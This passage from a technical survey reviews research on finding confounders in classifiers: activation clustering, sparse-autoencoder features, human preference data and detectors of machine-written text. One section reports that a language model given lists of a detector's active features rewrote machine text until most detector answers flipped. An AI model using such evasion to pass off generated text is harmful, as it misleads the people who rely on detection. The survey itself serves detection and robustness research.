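The detector is equally bad in every row, but its accuracy rises as the evidence of its flaw disappears. The last row still has 2,000 errors to cluster, but in none of them does a full stop point to the wrong author.

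Wrong labels make this worse. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) points out that a classifier appears to make an error when it correctly classifies a mislabelled example, so mislabelled majority examples can dominate the error set. For example, a detector might always follow the full stop, which matches the true author in 95% of texts. If annotators mislabel 10% of texts at random, 9.5% of all texts are apparent errors caused by a wrong label, and only 4.5% are errors caused by the full stop not matching the true author.

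One way to detect a confounder with no exceptions is to use outside information. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this for language models, which developers first train on broad text and then fine-tune on a narrower set. The method searches the gradients (the weight changes computed from each example) for a hidden factor, such as a persona that runs through the fine-tuning examples. It assumes that the factor adds αᵢA to the gradient of example i, where the strength αᵢ varies between examples but the direction A does not. It also assumes that the factor and the task are independent in the broad text. The pretrained model then has not learned to associate them, so the factor should produce a larger gradient than the task does. The method would not work for a confounder that already accompanied the task in pretraining.

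### Subgroups within a class

Clustering activations doesn't require any errors. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) justify it in *No Subclass Left Behind* by arguing that a classifier's answer depends only on its activations, so if its accuracy differs between two subgroups of a class, their distributions of activations must differ too. They may not differ enough to form separate clusters.

The GEORGE method first trains an ordinary classifier and takes the activations from its last layer before the output. Within each class, it compresses these activations to a few dimensions and clusters them. It chooses the number of clusters using the silhouette score, (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is a point's average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The clusters that matter are often small, so GEORGE splits the clusters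 further and discards splits that look spurious. Finally, it trains a new classifier with group DRO, using the clusters in place of known groups.

Accuracy on the worst cluster can reveal a problem before any retraining. On Waterbirds, the ordinary network's accuracy was 97.3% on average, 76.8% on the worst cluster and 63.3% on the worst true group. On CelebA, the three figures were 95.7%, 56.7% and 40.3%. Retraining raised accuracy on the worst true group to 76.2% on Waterbirds and 53.7% on CelebA. Group DRO, which used the true groups, reached 89.3% on CelebA.

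GEORGE did poorly on CelebA because its clusters were impure. One cluster contained at least 88% of the blond men, but they made up as little as 14% of its pictures, and the rest showed blond women. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered activations from BiT, a network pretrained on a very large image collection, at least 93% of the pictures in the matching cluster showed blond men, and worst-group accuracy after retraining rose to 87.3%. On the other data sets, the classifier's own activations worked better. Sohoni and colleagues had no automatic way to choose between the two sources of activations.

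Some clusters corresponded to style. In 60% of runs on handwritten digits, the sevens split into two groups written in different ways. On skin lesion data, the clusters separated photographs of benign lesions with a brightly coloured patch from those without one. About half the benign photographs had such a patch, which made them easy to classify. The classifier's AUROC was 0.957 on all photographs and 0.922 when those with patches were excluded. Retraining did not improve the AUROC on photographs without patches.

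In 70% of runs, the pictures without a patch split into further clusters. Doctors had needed a biopsy to diagnose at least 77% of the lesions in one cluster and under 7% of those in any other. AUROC on the biopsy cases was 0.875. This cluster seems to reflect real medical difficulty, whereas the patch is a confounder. Both appeared as groups of activations with different accuracy, and telling them apart required medical records and a look at the pictures.

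Clustering within classes also fails if the confounder matches the label perfectly, because neither class then has a subgroup to find. A heatmap could still reveal the confounder, for example by highlighting the full stop in every machine text.

### Putting a name to a cluster

GEORGE produces numbered clusters, which Ravuru and Srivastava call "opaque numeric indices". Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, tried to name them automatically. Their method, also called Domino, uses a network such as CLIP, which represents pictures and captions as vectors in the same space. It groups pictures using their vectors z, their labels y and the classifier's predictions ŷ, by maximising

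Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) P(zᵢ | j) P(yᵢ | j)^γ P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

where j is a group. A larger γ favours groups that share a type of error over groups that look alike. To name a group, Domino averages its vectors, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose vector best matches the result.

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each, the classifier did badly on a known group because of a rare subclass, a spurious correlation or wrong labels. Their clustering method, Domino, found the group in 36% of tests, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For spurious correlations in photographs, it ranked the right name for the group first 41% of the time. But sorting the photographs by true and predicted label found these groups better than Domino's clustering did. A classifier that relies on a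 confounder makes predictable mistakes, so its false positives tend to share the confounder.

A description can fit a group of errors without identifying their cause. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) found that people formed different hypotheses about the same group of pictures, and that a description could fit most of a group even when the classifier didn't do badly on the full set of pictures matching it. For example, 50 misclassified film reviews might all mention a sequel, but if the classifier is right about 2,000 other reviews that mention one, its error rate on such reviews is only 2.4%. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) addresses this by collecting all the examples that fit a description before measuring accuracy on them.

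Some newer methods name confounders by using a fixed list of attributes or concepts, so they can't name a confounder outside that list. *HiBug2* (2025) describes a move towards labelling the attributes of each picture first and then searching for combinations with many errors. *CB-SLICE* (2026) clusters errors using a classifier that predicts named concepts before it predicts the label.

For text classifiers, *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) has two language models take turns refining a description of a cluster of errors. People understood a classifier's biases over 25% better, in relative terms, from these descriptions than from example texts. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that most work of this kind has covered images and a few narrow text tasks, such as sentiment analysis. A single right answer is often hard to define for generated text, so *BehaviorBox* looks for groups of texts on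 which one language model does better than another.

In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested how many human labels are needed to identify a group of comments from the activations of Llama 3.1, a language model. Their method starts with a few labelled members of the group, then has a person label the comments whose membership is most uncertain, so it only works for a group that someone already suspects. A few hundred labels were enough to identify comments about women or Christians accurately. For comments that readers had marked "disagree" or "sad", up to 1,000 labels brought little improvement. Groups with distinctive words therefore seem easier to find than groups that share a tone, even in activations that could represent both.

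The choice of representation made some difference. On the "disagree" comments, a linear classifier reached 81.0% accuracy with 3,500 labels on ordinary activations, and 83.0% with 1,000 labels on dictionary features. A small neural network reached 85.8% with 250 labels on ordinary activations, but it needed careful tuning.

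## Dictionary features as a source of candidates

Unlike clustering, a sparse autoencoder supplies a list of properties before the search for confounders begins. The search has four steps:

1. Run each text through the language model and then through the autoencoder's encoder, which gives an activation for every dictionary feature.
2. Rank the features by how well they predict the label.
3. Have a language model write an automatic description of the top ones.
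4. Judge which of these have nothing to do with the target concept.

### Ranking the features

Kantamneni and colleagues ranked features by the difference in their average activation between the two classes:

dᵢ = | (1/n₁) Σ zᵢ over positive texts − (1/n₀) Σ zᵢ over negative texts |

Here zᵢ is the activation of feature i on a text, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative texts. The k features with the largest d were kept.

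Suppose a collection has four machine texts and four human ones, and the autoencoder has four features:

| Feature | Machine texts | Human texts | d | d, rescaled | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software licences | 20, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5.00 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Final full stop | 3, 3, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2.25 | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| Sentences starting with "I" | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 2, 2 | 1.50 | 1.22 | 0.13 |
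| English prose | 9, 8, 9, 8 | 8, 9, 9, 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The licence feature has the largest d because it is very active on one text, although it doesn't help with the other seven. The fifth column divides d by the feature's root mean square (the square root of its average squared activation) over all eight texts. This moves the licence feature to third place, which agrees better with the AUROC values. The feature for sentences starting with "I" is useful despite its low AUROC, because it consistently indicates a human author.

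The other common ranking uses the weights of a sparse linear classifier. It predicts the label from all the features at once by minimising

(1/N) Σ ℓ(yₙ, w·zₙ + b) + λ‖w‖₁

where ℓ is the loss on one text. The penalty sets most of the weights to exactly zero, and the features with non-zero weights are the candidates. This gives a shorter list with fewer near-duplicates. But if the target concept and a confounder nearly always occur together, the classifier may keep only one of their two features, so a weight of zero doesn't rule a feature out as a confounder.

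### What 113 data sets turned up

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 binary classification tasks, such as predicting whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They ran each text through the language model Gemma 2 and used its activations at the last token. For each task, they took the 128 features with the largest d, tested how well each one predicted the label on its own, and had GPT-4o describe the best one.

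| Task | AUROC of the best feature | Its automatic description, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Is the phrase "living room" in the sentence? | 1.00 | Living rooms and parlours |
| Is the place in Italy? | 0.99 | Names of researchers and scientific authors |
| Is the news story fake? | 0.97 | Conspiracy theories and secretive organisations |
| Is the message spam? | 0.91 | Text messaging |
| Did ChatGPT write the text? | 0.82 | Statistical or numerical data |
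| Is the headline from the Obama years? | 0.78 | Strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation |

The ChatGPT row is the full-stop example from the start of this report. The ranking picked out the right feature, but the feature's description mentions numbers, and anyone who relied on it would have looked for statistics in the machine texts. Kantamneni and colleagues instead looked at where the feature was active and found it mostly on full stops and other punctuation. They then counted the last tokens of the texts and found that human and machine texts differed in how often they ended with a full stop or a space.

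Using the last token's activations probably made this confounder unusually easy to find. When a text ends in a full stop, the last token is often the full stop itself, so its activations represent it directly. Averaging over the whole text would mix those activations with those of every other token.

The Italy feature is also wrongly described, as a list of scientific authors. It identifies Italian places almost perfectly, so it must respond to something Italian, which a feature for author lists is unlikely to do. A reader who trusted the description would report a strange confounder in a task that may have none.

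The same doubt applies to the Obama headlines. Strings of numbers have no obvious connection to a presidency, and Kantamneni and colleagues list the feature as potentially spurious. The best feature for headlines from the Trump years had a similar description, which mentioned dates and percentages. Headline writers may have used numbers differently in different years, or the descriptions may be wrong again. Counting the digits in the headlines would help decide between these explanations.

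A feature that tracks text length had an AUROC of about 0.99 on three tasks from a collection of news articles. Its description was misleading and referred to mathematical and programming notation. If each task separates one category of article from all the others, length could separate the longest category and the shortest, but not a third. The difference in length may therefore come from how the tasks were constructed rather than from the news articles.

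### Whether the autoencoder was needed

Kantamneni and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether dictionary features make better classifiers. They compared classifiers trained on the features with five standard methods trained on the original activations. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first with the dictionary classifiers among the options and then without them. Including the dictionary classifiers slightly lowered the average test score. These classifiers also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce or the classes were unbalanced, and they did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

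Ordinary logistic regression also found the full stop. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a classifier trained on the same human and ChatGPT texts on more than 2.5 million tokens of general text. Six of the ten tokens with the highest average scores contained a full stop. In an earlier forum post, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels had been more optimistic about dictionary features, but they later added an update saying that logistic regression had worked just as well, even on the case studies that had most excited them.

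Peng and colleagues reply that such comparisons test the wrong use of dictionary features. Detecting basketball players starts from an already named concept, and dictionary features have no advantage there because a reconstruction cannot contain more information than the activations it is computed from. Peng and colleagues say the features are strong at finding concepts that nobody has named, since the autoencoder supplies a list to choose from. Errors also matter less in this use, because once a candidate has a name, an analyst can label the texts for it directly and discard the feature.

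The second point fits the full-stop case well, because Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed the confounder by counting last tokens, without using the autoencoder. The first point fits less well, because nobody had named the full stop in advance and a simple method was also able to discover it. Peng and colleagues count the study as negative evidence about known concepts only, and their account of it doesn't cover this discovery.

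This is only one case, and it favoured logistic regression because the researchers ran that check after the dictionary feature had shown them what to look for. The confounder was also a single token, so a list of high-scoring tokens was enough to reveal it. A classifier has one set of weights, so if it relied on punctuation, formality and length together, its highest-scoring tokens would reflect a mixture of the three. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that dictionary features have a theoretical advantage here, because they can separate several properties of different importance.

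In another of their cases, the features had a small practical advantage. CoLA is a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature was active on ungrammatical text, including sentences labelled as grammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco". The majority vote of three language models disagreed with the labels on 25% of 1,000 sentences. Logistic regression also helped reveal these errors, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, probably because logistic regression had learned from the wrong labels, whereas the autoencoder was trained without labels.

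### Hypotheses from a sparse autoencoder

The best evidence for the claim about discovery comes from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. They looked for properties that predict which of two headlines gets more clicks, how many stars a restaurant review gives, and the party of a speaker in the US Congress. Their autoencoder works on embeddings of whole texts and has only about a thousand features, because they train it on the texts they want to study.

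A sparse linear model selects 20 features for each task. GPT-4o then writes several descriptions of each feature, and the description that best matches the feature's activity on 200 further texts becomes the hypothesis.

Movva and colleagues also proved how much can be lost when a description replaces a feature. Let Z be 1 if the feature is active on a text and 0 if it isn't, and let Ẑ be 1 if the text fits the description. The label Y lies between 0 and 1. The *separation score* S(Z) is the difference in the average label between texts with Z = 1 and texts with Z = 0, ignoring the sign, and S(Ẑ) is the same for the description. Then

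|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min{precision, recall}) / min{P(Ẑ = 0), P(Z = 0)}

Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the feature. Recall is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the description.

Suppose a feature is active on 5% of texts and has a separation score of 0.30. If its description has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.85, the right-hand side is 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16, so the described property must have a separation score of at least 0.14. If the precision is only 0.60, the right-hand side rises to 0.43, which is more than the feature's score of 0.30. The description may then not predict the label at all, which is the risk with a description like the Italy feature's.

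To test the hypotheses, they had a language model label unseen texts for all 20 properties and fitted a single regression on all the labels. A hypothesis counted as significant if it passed a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests. They compared the method with BERTopic, a topic model that clusters embeddings; NLParam, which has a language model describe the units of a network trained on the labels; and HypoGeniC, which shows labelled examples to a language model and asks it for hypotheses.

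| Method | Headlines | Restaurant reviews | Congress | Cost for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

Counting significant hypotheses favors methods that find a wide range of predictors. This suits a search for confounders, because the confounder that matters may not be the strongest predictor. HypoGeniC's best hypotheses for the reviews, such as disappointment with the overall experience, were highly predictive but close to restating the task.

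The features also captured patterns that word counts miss. An earlier study of Congress listed 300 phrases typical of one party. Those phrases alone predicted the party with an AUROC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run raised this to 0.74. After controlling for the phrases, 28 of the 33 hypotheses remained significant. For example, the phrase "oil companies" is typical of Democrats but doesn't show what they said about the companies. The corresponding hypothesis is that the speaker criticises them.

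This is evidence that dictionary features are good at finding unnamed properties that predict a label, but not that they are good at finding confounders. The study did not examine what any existing classifier relies on, and many of its hypotheses describe part of the target concept. For example, a diner's plan to return to a restaurant is probably a sign that the diner liked it, so it isn't a confounder.

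An analyst who already knows some confounders can exclude them from the search. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step to find features that predict the label after accounting for variables the researcher has named. If length is a known confounder, for instance, features that predict the label only because they track length should drop out.

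### What people reward in a chatbot's answer

Controlling for length is especially useful in preference data, where people compare two responses from a language model and often prefer the longer one. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven such data sets. They trained an autoencoder on the difference between the two responses' embeddings, so each feature represents a way the responses differ. The autoencoder had only 32 features, and about four were active for any pair.

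They kept the features whose descriptions matched their activity significantly better than chance. For each of these, they fitted

P(first response wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where σ converts the sum into a probability, z is the feature's activation and ℓ is the difference in word count. The coefficient β measures the association between the feature and winning among pairs with the same difference in length. If z is in standard deviations and β is 0.5, an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.5, or about 1.65.

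| Data set | Property of the response | Change in win rate, points | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

The sustainability result is a good example of a candidate confounder. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically left or centre, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain it. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's question, so the annotators seem to have been rejecting irrelevant answers. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it. Movva and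 colleagues warn of this but did not test for it.

The result on refusals is different, because the LMArena users really did prefer the response that complied, often with a harmful request. Developers who want a safe model don't want it to learn that preference. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs on which the refusal feature was most active and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety section of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%, and its performance on the other sections hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing these labels changed what the model learned. However, the pairs may have had more in common than the feature's description captures.

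The evidence for most of the features is only correlational, and Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure that the features cause people's choices. They recommend reading examples with a range of activations before relying on a feature's description. They also compared the features with explanations that some annotators had written. At least one of the active features matched the annotator's reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

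The embeddings also limit what this search can find. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because the embeddings are unlikely to represent whether an answer is correct. On such questions, people might seem to prefer confident wording when they were really choosing the correct answer.

### Judging which features are unrelated to the task

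The last step is to separate confounders from properties that belong to the target concept. Because there are thousands of features, researchers usually use a language model to sort them by their descriptions. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on three tasks where dictionary classifiers had done badly on a different kind of text. For each task, they took the eight features with the largest d and had OpenAI's o1 rank them by relevance, with any that seemed spurious at the bottom. If the low-ranked features were confounders, dropping them should improve the classifier's results on the new texts.

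In one task, a classifier trained on English sentences had to detect the phrase "living room" in new French texts. The table shows five of the eight features.

| Rank by o1 | Description, shortened | AUROC, English | AUROC, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | Locations, particularly indoor spaces | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 3 | Rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
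| 7 | Technical terms about computers and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 8 | Scientific experiments and laboratory equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Keeping only the first feature instead of all eight raised AUROC by 0.024 on the French sentences and by 0.052 on a logical-entailment task. On the third task, deciding whether a historical figure was a politician, AUROC evidently fell by 0.077. The main text of the paper says that it "increases by 0.077 after pruning", but concludes from this that the task needs all eight features, and the appendix says that pruning failed on this task.

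Two small gains and a larger loss are weak support for pruning by description, and the gains were tiny compared with the damage from the change of text. The living-room feature dropped from 1.00 to 0.64, although its description fits the task perfectly. Kantamneni and colleagues translated "living room" into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English phrase and completely inactive on the French one. It responds to English wording as well as to the concept, which a judge can't know from the description alone.

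The feature that o1 ranked last did as well on the French sentences as the one it ranked first. They scored 0.65 and 0.64, a difference that is meaningless with only 300 test sentences. The description of the last-ranked feature may be wrong, or the test sentences may have their own confounder. Similarly, if the description of the technical-terms feature is right, its AUROC of 0.92 suggests that the sentences with and without "living room" came from different kinds of text.

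In *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) went further and trained classifiers to avoid features that a language model judged irrelevant. They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on general chatbot queries, then adapted it to each task. GPT-4o-mini summarised the ten passages that most strongly activated each feature and rated its relevance as "yes", "probably", "maybe" or "no". Features with a clear meaning counted as unintended unless they were rated "yes". For detecting toxic requests, a feature for finding out where someone's boss lives was relevant, while features for the word "According" and for repairs with glue were not.

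The method first subtracts the active unintended features from the representation. A classifier can get round this by using related features that remain. For example, deleting an applicant's gender from a job application has little effect if the name is still there. Wu and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the classifier's loss:

loss = CE(y, f(x⁺)) + β Σ |θ·wⱼ|

Here x⁺ is the representation after the subtraction, θ holds the classifier's weights, wⱼ is the direction of unintended feature j, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an unintended feature has the direction w = (1, 0), and a related one that the judge missed has the direction (0.8, 0.6). A classifier that relies only on the missed feature has θ = (0.8, 0.6), so θ·w is 0.8 and the penalty discourages relying on that feature too.

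They tested the method on detecting toxic requests, predicting preferences between responses, and distinguishing two respiratory diseases from doctor-patient conversations. The toxicity and diagnosis results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on the positive class. The preference results are accuracies.

| Task | Ordinary classifier | Best other method | Subtraction only | Subtraction and penalty |
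|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic requests | 41.0 | 44.8 | 40.8 | 50.4 |
| Preferences | 69.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 72.4 |
| Diagnosis | 63.2 | 65.2 | 64.1 | 68.2 |

Subtraction alone made little difference or did harm, so nearly all of the improvement came from the penalty. The gain on toxic requests is large, and the classifier was trained on a different collection of conversations, so the ordinary classifier could plausibly have scored low because it relied on a confounder. The diagnosis result is much less certain because the data set has only 529 conversations and the score's standard deviation between runs was 6.1 points, twice the lead over the best other method.

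The results don't establish that the language model's judgements produced the benefit. The other methods were general ways of preventing overfitting, such as penalising large weights, and none penalised an equal number of randomly chosen features. If that had worked equally well, the benefit would have come from restricting the classifier rather than from identifying its confounders.

### Inside detectors of machine-written text

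In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 2 to tell human from machine texts, the same task in which the full stop had turned up as a confounder. They used 610,000 documents from a research competition called COLING. They then adapted sparse autoencoders to the model's activations at four layers, recorded each feature's highest activation in each document, and trained a sparse linear classifier on these values. The final detector uses only features with accurate descriptions.

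To measure the accuracy of a feature's description, they gave a language model the description and 50 documents, and asked it to sort the documents into bands by how active the feature was on each, from inactive to most active. The score is the rank correlation between these bands and the true ones. It is 1 if the model puts every document in the right band, and close to 0 if the description is useless. They dropped every feature that scored below 0.7.

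This threshold makes sense when building a detector, because a discarded feature can no longer affect the answer directly. It is riskier when auditing an existing detector, because a confounder with a bad description would disappear from the list while the detector kept using it. The punctuation feature that Kantamneni and colleagues found might well have failed such a test.

Dugan and colleagues built two more versions from the original Gemma 2, which had not been trained as a detector. One used ready-made autoencoders, and the other used autoencoders adapted to the COLING texts. The table gives AUROC for the detector itself and for all three versions with the description threshold applied. RAID is a separate benchmark, and the second and third columns show results on later COLING test sets that differ from the training data.

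| Classifier | Similar to training | COLING, second set | COLING, third set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained detector | 0.998 | 0.925 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Features of the trained detector | 0.992 | 0.911 | 0.824 | 0.920 |
| Features of the original model, adapted | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| Features of the original model, ready-made | 0.952 | 0.938 | 0.882 | 0.930 |

The trained detector's features reproduced its strengths and weaknesses. This is expected, because the autoencoder learns to rebuild the detector's activations, which training had already shaped to separate the COLING texts. At the last of the four layers, only about 7 features were active at a time, compared with 74 in the original model. The detector may have discarded much of what the original model represented about a text, including information that would have helped with unfamiliar texts. If so, an autoencoder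 trained on the detector cannot recover that information.

In the original model, the labels affected only the weights of the linear classifier, not the activations. Dugan and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned features typical of machine-written text from its general training, but they leave this for future work. Features with poor descriptions also seem to have been useful. Without the threshold, the ready-made features scored 0.942 on the third COLING set instead of 0.882.

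A classifier can do well on new texts and still rely on confounders. The most influential of the ready-made features on COLING included HTML code and the standard wording of software licences, which indicate where a text came from rather than who wrote it. Dugan and colleagues suspect that classifiers built on the original model rely more on such shortcuts. But those classifiers also generalise better, which is hard to reconcile with this suspicion unless the new test sets contain some of the same sources or many other features make up for the shortcuts.

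The audit revealed the most on peer reviews of scientific papers. Dugan and colleagues trained detectors to tell human reviews from those written by GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, and every detector had an AUROC that rounds to 1.00, including one based on counts of punctuation, parts of speech and function words. They took this as a sign of confounders, so they ablated each feature and examined the ones that changed the detector's score the most.

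| Description, shortened | Points to | Active in human reviews | Active in machine reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double colon after a bold heading | GPT-4o | 11 | 54,293 |
| The word "potential" | GPT-4o | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| The word "thorough" | Llama | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| Opening square bracket in a list | Llama | 7 | 22,541 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | Human | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "Seem" or "seems" in an opinion | Human | 59,993 | 1,133 |
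| Closing bracket, then a full stop | Human | 45,779 | 30 |

Some of these are plausible writing habits, such as reviewers using "I" and hedging with "seems", or language models often using the word "thorough". Others look more like traces of data preparation. The square brackets could come from software that saved the machine reviews as lists. It would also be odd if language models almost never closed a bracket at the end of a sentence.

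The counts show how often a feature was active, not how often the described pattern occurred. Dugan and colleagues warn that descriptions tend to be too broad. If a feature is active on "Tom" only after "Hello", and the data contain no other Toms, the description will probably be just "Tom" and still get a perfect score. They had language models turn some of the descriptions into search patterns and compared the matches with the features' activity. About half of these descriptions fitted almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Searching the reviews for a closing bracket followed by a full stop would quickly show whether this description is too broad.

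To test whether the detectors rely on the described properties, Dugan and colleagues had a language model rewrite documents to remove one property at a time. On the peer reviews, the effect of a rewrite on the detector's score correlated with the feature's importance at 0.69 to 0.81, compared with only 0.36 to 0.62 on COLING. The rewrites also changed features they were not meant to change, so some of the effect may be due to other properties.

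They also had a language model disguise whole machine-written documents. Asking it only to make the text more human changed the detectors' answers for at most 8.7% of documents. When the model was given a list of the active features and repeated the rewrite three times, 60% to 100% of the answers changed, depending on the detector and the data. The lists therefore covered much of what the detectors were using.

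Researchers disagree about whether these properties are confounders. Kantamneni and colleagues called the full stop spurious because punctuation is unrelated to a text's content. Dugan and colleagues argue that a detector has good reason to use a formatting quirk if machine-written text shows it consistently in many contexts. By that standard, a preference for "thorough" could be legitimate evidence if it also appears outside peer reviews, but a square bracket would not be if it was added by the software that saved the file. To test whether the software added the bracket, someone could collect new reviews from the same models and store them the same way as the human ones.

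## Experiments with planted or labelled confounders

Dugan and colleagues found stray square brackets in machine-written peer reviews, but nobody could be certain whether the brackets were a confounder or whether the list of features had missed a worse one. Experimenters can check both if they choose the confounder themselves. They take texts labelled for two properties, build training data in which the two always agree, and use one as the target. A good search should then find the other property, and removing it should improve accuracy on texts where the two vary independently.

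### Nurses and professors

Several later studies reuse an experiment from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). The experiment used Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies labelled by profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The classifier was linear and was trained on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, averaged over each biography. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

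Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each dictionary feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies.
2. Have a person inspect the features with the largest effects and judge whether each is relevant to profession.
3. Ablate the irrelevant ones.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biographies.

The first step measures how much the loss would change if a feature's activation a were zero. With the loss m = −log p(correct label), the effect is

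m(a = 0) − m(a) ≈ −a · ∂m/∂a

The approximation on the right avoids rerunning the model for every feature. If a is 4 and the gradient ∂m/∂a is −0.3, ablating the feature raises the loss by about 1.2, which cuts the probability of the correct label to about 30% of what it was. A single gradient can be misleading, so Marks and colleagues used gradients at ten values between zero and the actual activation.

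This left 67 features to inspect. For each one, they looked at general texts that activated it and at the words it made the language model more likely to predict. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant. One of these was active on female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept a feature for nursing words such as "RN".

In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, counting "nurse" as female. The ideal is 50%.

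| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Classifier limited to 20 keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data (oracle) | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

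The first two columns together show how strongly the original classifier relied on gender. It must have correctly classified about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about a quarter of the male nurses and female professors. Ablation raised accuracy on the second group to about 85%, and retraining raised it to 91%.

The retraining result is more surprising because gender still predicted every training label. The new classifier could have relied on gender again if enough information about it had remained. Its gender accuracy was only 52.0%, so the 55 features seem to have carried most of the gender information that a linear classifier could easily use.

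Neurons were much less useful. Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of them, so they dropped the human judgment step and used the balanced data to pick the 55 neurons that contributed most to gender accuracy. Even with this advantage, the neuron version's accuracy on profession was 13 points lower than SHIFT's.

The experiment is better evidence that SHIFT can remove a confounder than that it can help discover one. SHIFT didn't use gender labels, and the person judging the features only had to decide whether each was relevant to profession. But Marks and colleagues had planted the confounder themselves, so they knew what to expect. A stricter test would give the features to people who knew only the classifier's purpose.

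The features were also unusually easy to interpret. Machine learning researchers rated the interpretability of features on a scale from 0 to 100. The features with the largest effects in this classifier averaged 81.5, compared with 52.8 for randomly chosen ones. Many of the features with large effects detected gendered pronouns or names.

### When the dictionary lacks the feature

A person can only remove features that the dictionary contains. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tested this in *Decoding Dark Matter* by repeating the experiment with dictionaries an eighth of the size. They used gender labels instead of human judgement to choose which features to ablate. Worst-group accuracy was 48.6%, and retraining raised it only to 57.1%. The retrained classifier still had a gender accuracy of 68.8%, presumably because the small dictionaries didn't capture all the gender information in the representation.

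They then trained the small dictionaries further on 8 million tokens of text resembling the biographies, which they retrieved from a general collection using five biographies as examples. This raised worst-group accuracy to 78.8% before retraining and 88.5% after. An analyst could do the same without knowing the confounder, since finding similar text doesn't require labels.

For full-sized dictionaries, the same extra training apparently raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%. This comparison is less reliable because part of the gain may come from a different way of selecting features. The figures for the ordinary dictionaries are identical to those Marks and colleagues got using human judgement, whereas Muhamed and colleagues used gender labels to choose the features and tuned how many to ablate.

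### CircuitLasso

SHIFT also becomes slow on larger models because it has to compute gradients through the language model. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which instead fits a sparse linear classifier to the dictionary features at one layer and ranks the features by their weights. On Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT. Neither figure includes the time a person spent reading the features.

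The evidence of reliance comes from the ablation that follows.

| Method | Profession, 2B model | Worst group, 2B | Profession, 9B model | Worst group, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
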